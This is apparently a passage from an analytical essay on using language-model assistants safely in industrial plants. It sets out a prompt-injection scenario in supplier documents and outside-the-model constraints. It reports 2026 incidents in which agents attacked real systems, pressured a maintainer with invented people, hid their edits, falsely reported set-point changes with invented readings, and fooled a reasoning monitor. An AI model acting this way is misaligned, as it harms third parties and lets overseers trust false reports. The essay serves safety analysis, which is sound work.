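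They call this a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and experts would have to estimate many of the numbers. It covers only novices with less than $30,000, and it doesn't suit harms that need just a few answers. The argument also requires the model to behave in tests as it will in use, and a developer would have to show this again for each new model. Feakins (2026) argues in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that alignment researchers' attempts to borrow from safety assurance, the field that developed safety cases, have significant limitations.

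### An illustrative plant assistant

Industrial plants already use language models. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant that helps engineers at two gas power plants trace why equipment shut down. It can read data and give advice but cannot change anything. *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) describes models that could change set-points, the target values a control system is meant to maintain, in a real test plant that supplies very dry air.

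In an illustrative example that falls between these two, a chemical plant adds an assistant to the reaction vessel described earlier. The assistant reads maintenance logs and supplier documents and can propose new set-points, which an operator accepts or rejects.

The owner wants to prevent four losses: injury or death, a destroyed vessel, lost production, and theft of the secret recipe. Hazards that could cause these losses include pressure above the vessel's limit, a protective layer out of service during a reaction, operators with false beliefs about the plant's state, and the recipe reaching an outsider. The table gives the control structure.

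| Who or what | Can do | Relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Propose a set-point | Logs, supplier documents, recent readings |
| Operator | Accept or reject a proposal, or enter a set-point directly | The assistant's explanation, displays, alarms |
| Control system | Move the valves | Sensors |
| Safety system | Cut off the feed | Its own sensors |
| Maintenance staff | Isolate equipment or bypass the safety system | Schedules and inspections |

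One unsafe action would be the assistant proposing a higher pressure target while staff have isolated the relief valve for inspection. The same proposal would be harmless on most days, so a test that checked only the proposed number would pass it.

### Tracing the proposal to its causes

The cause could be an accident, such as the assistant missing the "not" in a log entry that lists the relief valve as "not back in service". In Fu and Gabriel's first prototype, a model made errors of this kind when it read 6,979 pages of printed control logic. It sometimes dropped the sign for "not", only 51% of the connections it reported were correct, and it reproduced 36% of the equations exactly. The results for single pages had looked plausible, so the team discovered the extent of the problem only when it processed the whole document. The final system uses ordinary code to build its map of the plant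 from the control software's own export, and the model only interprets questions and explains results.

The cause could also be an attack. Someone could hide instructions in a supplier's document for the assistant to propose the higher target and describe the valve as working. Or the document could contain a false figure for the vessel's pressure limit, without any instructions.

The next table sets out how much training would probably help. These are judgements, based partly on the experiments described earlier.

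| Cause | Ordinary alignment training | Training on planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant misreads the log | Helps a little if it teaches the assistant to admit doubt | No help |
| A technician wrote the log wrongly | No help | No help |
| A document contains a planted instruction | Little help, because raising a target is a normal request | Large reduction, but not to zero |
| A document contains a false figure | Little help | Little help |
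| The assistant says it checked the valve but didn't | Helps if it rewards honesty | No help |

The last cause is a real problem. In at least four of Joo and Kim's 14 live runs, the models reported set-point changes that they had not made. In one run, a model issued no command for more than three hours while reporting five changes, four of them with invented confirmation readings.

Planted instructions remain a threat even after good training. If the assistant follows 5% of them and the attempts are independent, an attacker who gets 20 documents containing planted instructions into the library has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

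The operator might catch any of these errors, but is a weaker check than the control structure suggests. If the assistant wrongly reports that the valve is working, an operator who reads its explanation instead of the log will make the same mistake. The two checks aren't independent, so engineers can't multiply their error rates to estimate how often both will fail.

A constraint outside the model can cover all five causes. For example, a simple program could refuse any increase in the pressure target unless a switch on the pipework shows that the relief valve is in service. The program doesn't read logs, supplier documents or explanations, so neither a missed "not" nor a planted sentence can affect it.

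Joo and Kim's plant had a layer of this kind, which checked each command against a list of permitted set-points and limits on the size and speed of changes. It refused 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen named a set-point that the run didn't allow, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. Nobody was attacking the plant, and the models did not know the limits in advance, so they learned about them through some of the refusals. The models still brought the plant to its target in 12 of the 14 runs, so the layer still let them do useful work.

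Such a program prevents only the hazards that somebody thought of. For instance, it would not stop the assistant from leaking the recipe. Preventing that requires a separate limit on what the assistant can send. An intruder who could rewrite the program or forge the switch's signal would also defeat it, so it needs the same protection as the safety system. Still, controls like this deserve most of the effort. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, concludes that limiting the effect of a wrong or adversarial output matters more than improving average behaviour.

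### The official guidance

On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, a guide for plants that want to use AI. "Operational technology" means the computers that run physical equipment. According to CISA, language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants.

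The stated reason is reliability, since models can invent plausible but false information and an operator may act on it. The guidance lists prompt injection separately, under cybersecurity risks, though it notes that these can also endanger physical safety.

Separate entries make the list easier to use, but an owner who works through them one at a time may miss that a misread log and a planted instruction can lead to the same unsafe proposal. The reliability argument will also weaken as models improve. If an assistant misreads only one log in a million, its owner may conclude that it can now decide whether the vessel is safe to run without its relief valve. But that error rate doesn't measure how the assistant responds to a document written to deceive it. Security is therefore a second reason for the rule, and the guidance could state it more plainly.

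The guidance would probably allow the plant assistant as an adviser. It recommends keeping a person involved in important decisions, keeping a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and sending data out of the plant's network so that the AI system doesn't need lasting access to it. The plant could copy its logs to a separate server for the assistant, and the operator could enter any accepted set-point by hand. But an engineer or the fixed program should decide whether the pressure can safely rise while the relief valve is isolated, because that is a safety decision.

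### Agents that attacked real systems

An agent can also break its limits without being attacked or simply misreading something, as happened in several tests in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes a case in which a configuration error gave the models internet access from one in which the testers gave them access deliberately.

The configuration error affected security exercises that an outside company had built for Anthropic. In the exercises, Claude models had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional organisation's computer. They were told that they had no internet access, but they did, and four models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or similar credential from one of them to enter a security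 company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had deliberately allowed internet access in its own exercise, because a human attacker would have it. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure a volunteer maintainer, who refused. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but said that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

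Both organisations had switched off the filters that normally block such work, so these results don't show how often the released products would behave this way. The models still had their alignment training. UK AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, partly because that training had seemed to make such instructions unnecessary.

### Accident or insider?

An insider is someone with legitimate access who may misuse it, like the Germanwings co-pilot. Some researchers treat an AI agent as a possible insider. They ask what would happen if it had bad intentions and design limits that would still hold, whether or not they believe it has them. Mylius's analysis starts from this position.

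UK AISI's evidence gives some support to this approach. When people questioned the malicious code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left messages offering to collaborate with other agents, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left. An analyst who assumed that safeguards fail only by chance would overestimate how well they work against an agent like this, which keeps looking for ways around them. FRAM has the same weakness because, as Carlucci and colleagues note, it assumes people and systems are doing their best in imperfect conditions. That would be false of an agent that adapted its behaviour to avoid its monitors.

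The case for calling these events accidents is also strong. No person intended the harm, so the events are safety problems under a definition based on human intent, such as that of Lin and colleagues. Anthropic found that the models in its four incidents pursued nothing beyond the exercise and never tried to hide what they had done. Ordinary mistakes also contributed, as in some of UK AISI's runs, where faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. The word "insider" may suggest a motive that nobody has shown, and distract from whoever left the network open.

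Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, treated the events as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they could see was simulated. In September, Anthropic concluded instead that the models were misaligned. It had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original record with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning can also defeat a safeguard. One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor accepted the claim that the surroundings were simulated.

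When engineers design limits for an agent, the label matters less than how persistently the agent searches. An agent that can't complete its task by one route may try the rest, whereas a faulty valve doesn't look for another way to fail. Engineers should therefore judge the limits by the least protected route, as they would for an attacker. At the chemical works, the fixed program would have to guard every set-point that affects pressure, not just the pressure target, because an assistant trying to raise production could propose a higher temperature or a faster feed, which may also raise the pressure. UK AISI similarly said of its own tests that good containment should not depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries.

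Better alignment reduces this risk more directly than it reduces the risk from outside attackers. The harm starts with the model's own behaviour, so training that changes the behaviour removes the cause, whereas training against jailbreaks or planted instructions has to withstand someone else's efforts. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a test that the training had not included.

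A rate of 30% is still high, although Anthropic designed the test to provoke this behaviour and is unsure how well it predicts behaviour on real systems. Anthropic's usual pre-release checks had also not detected misalignment this severe, so developers can't yet rely on such checks to show that the problem is gone. The company believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.
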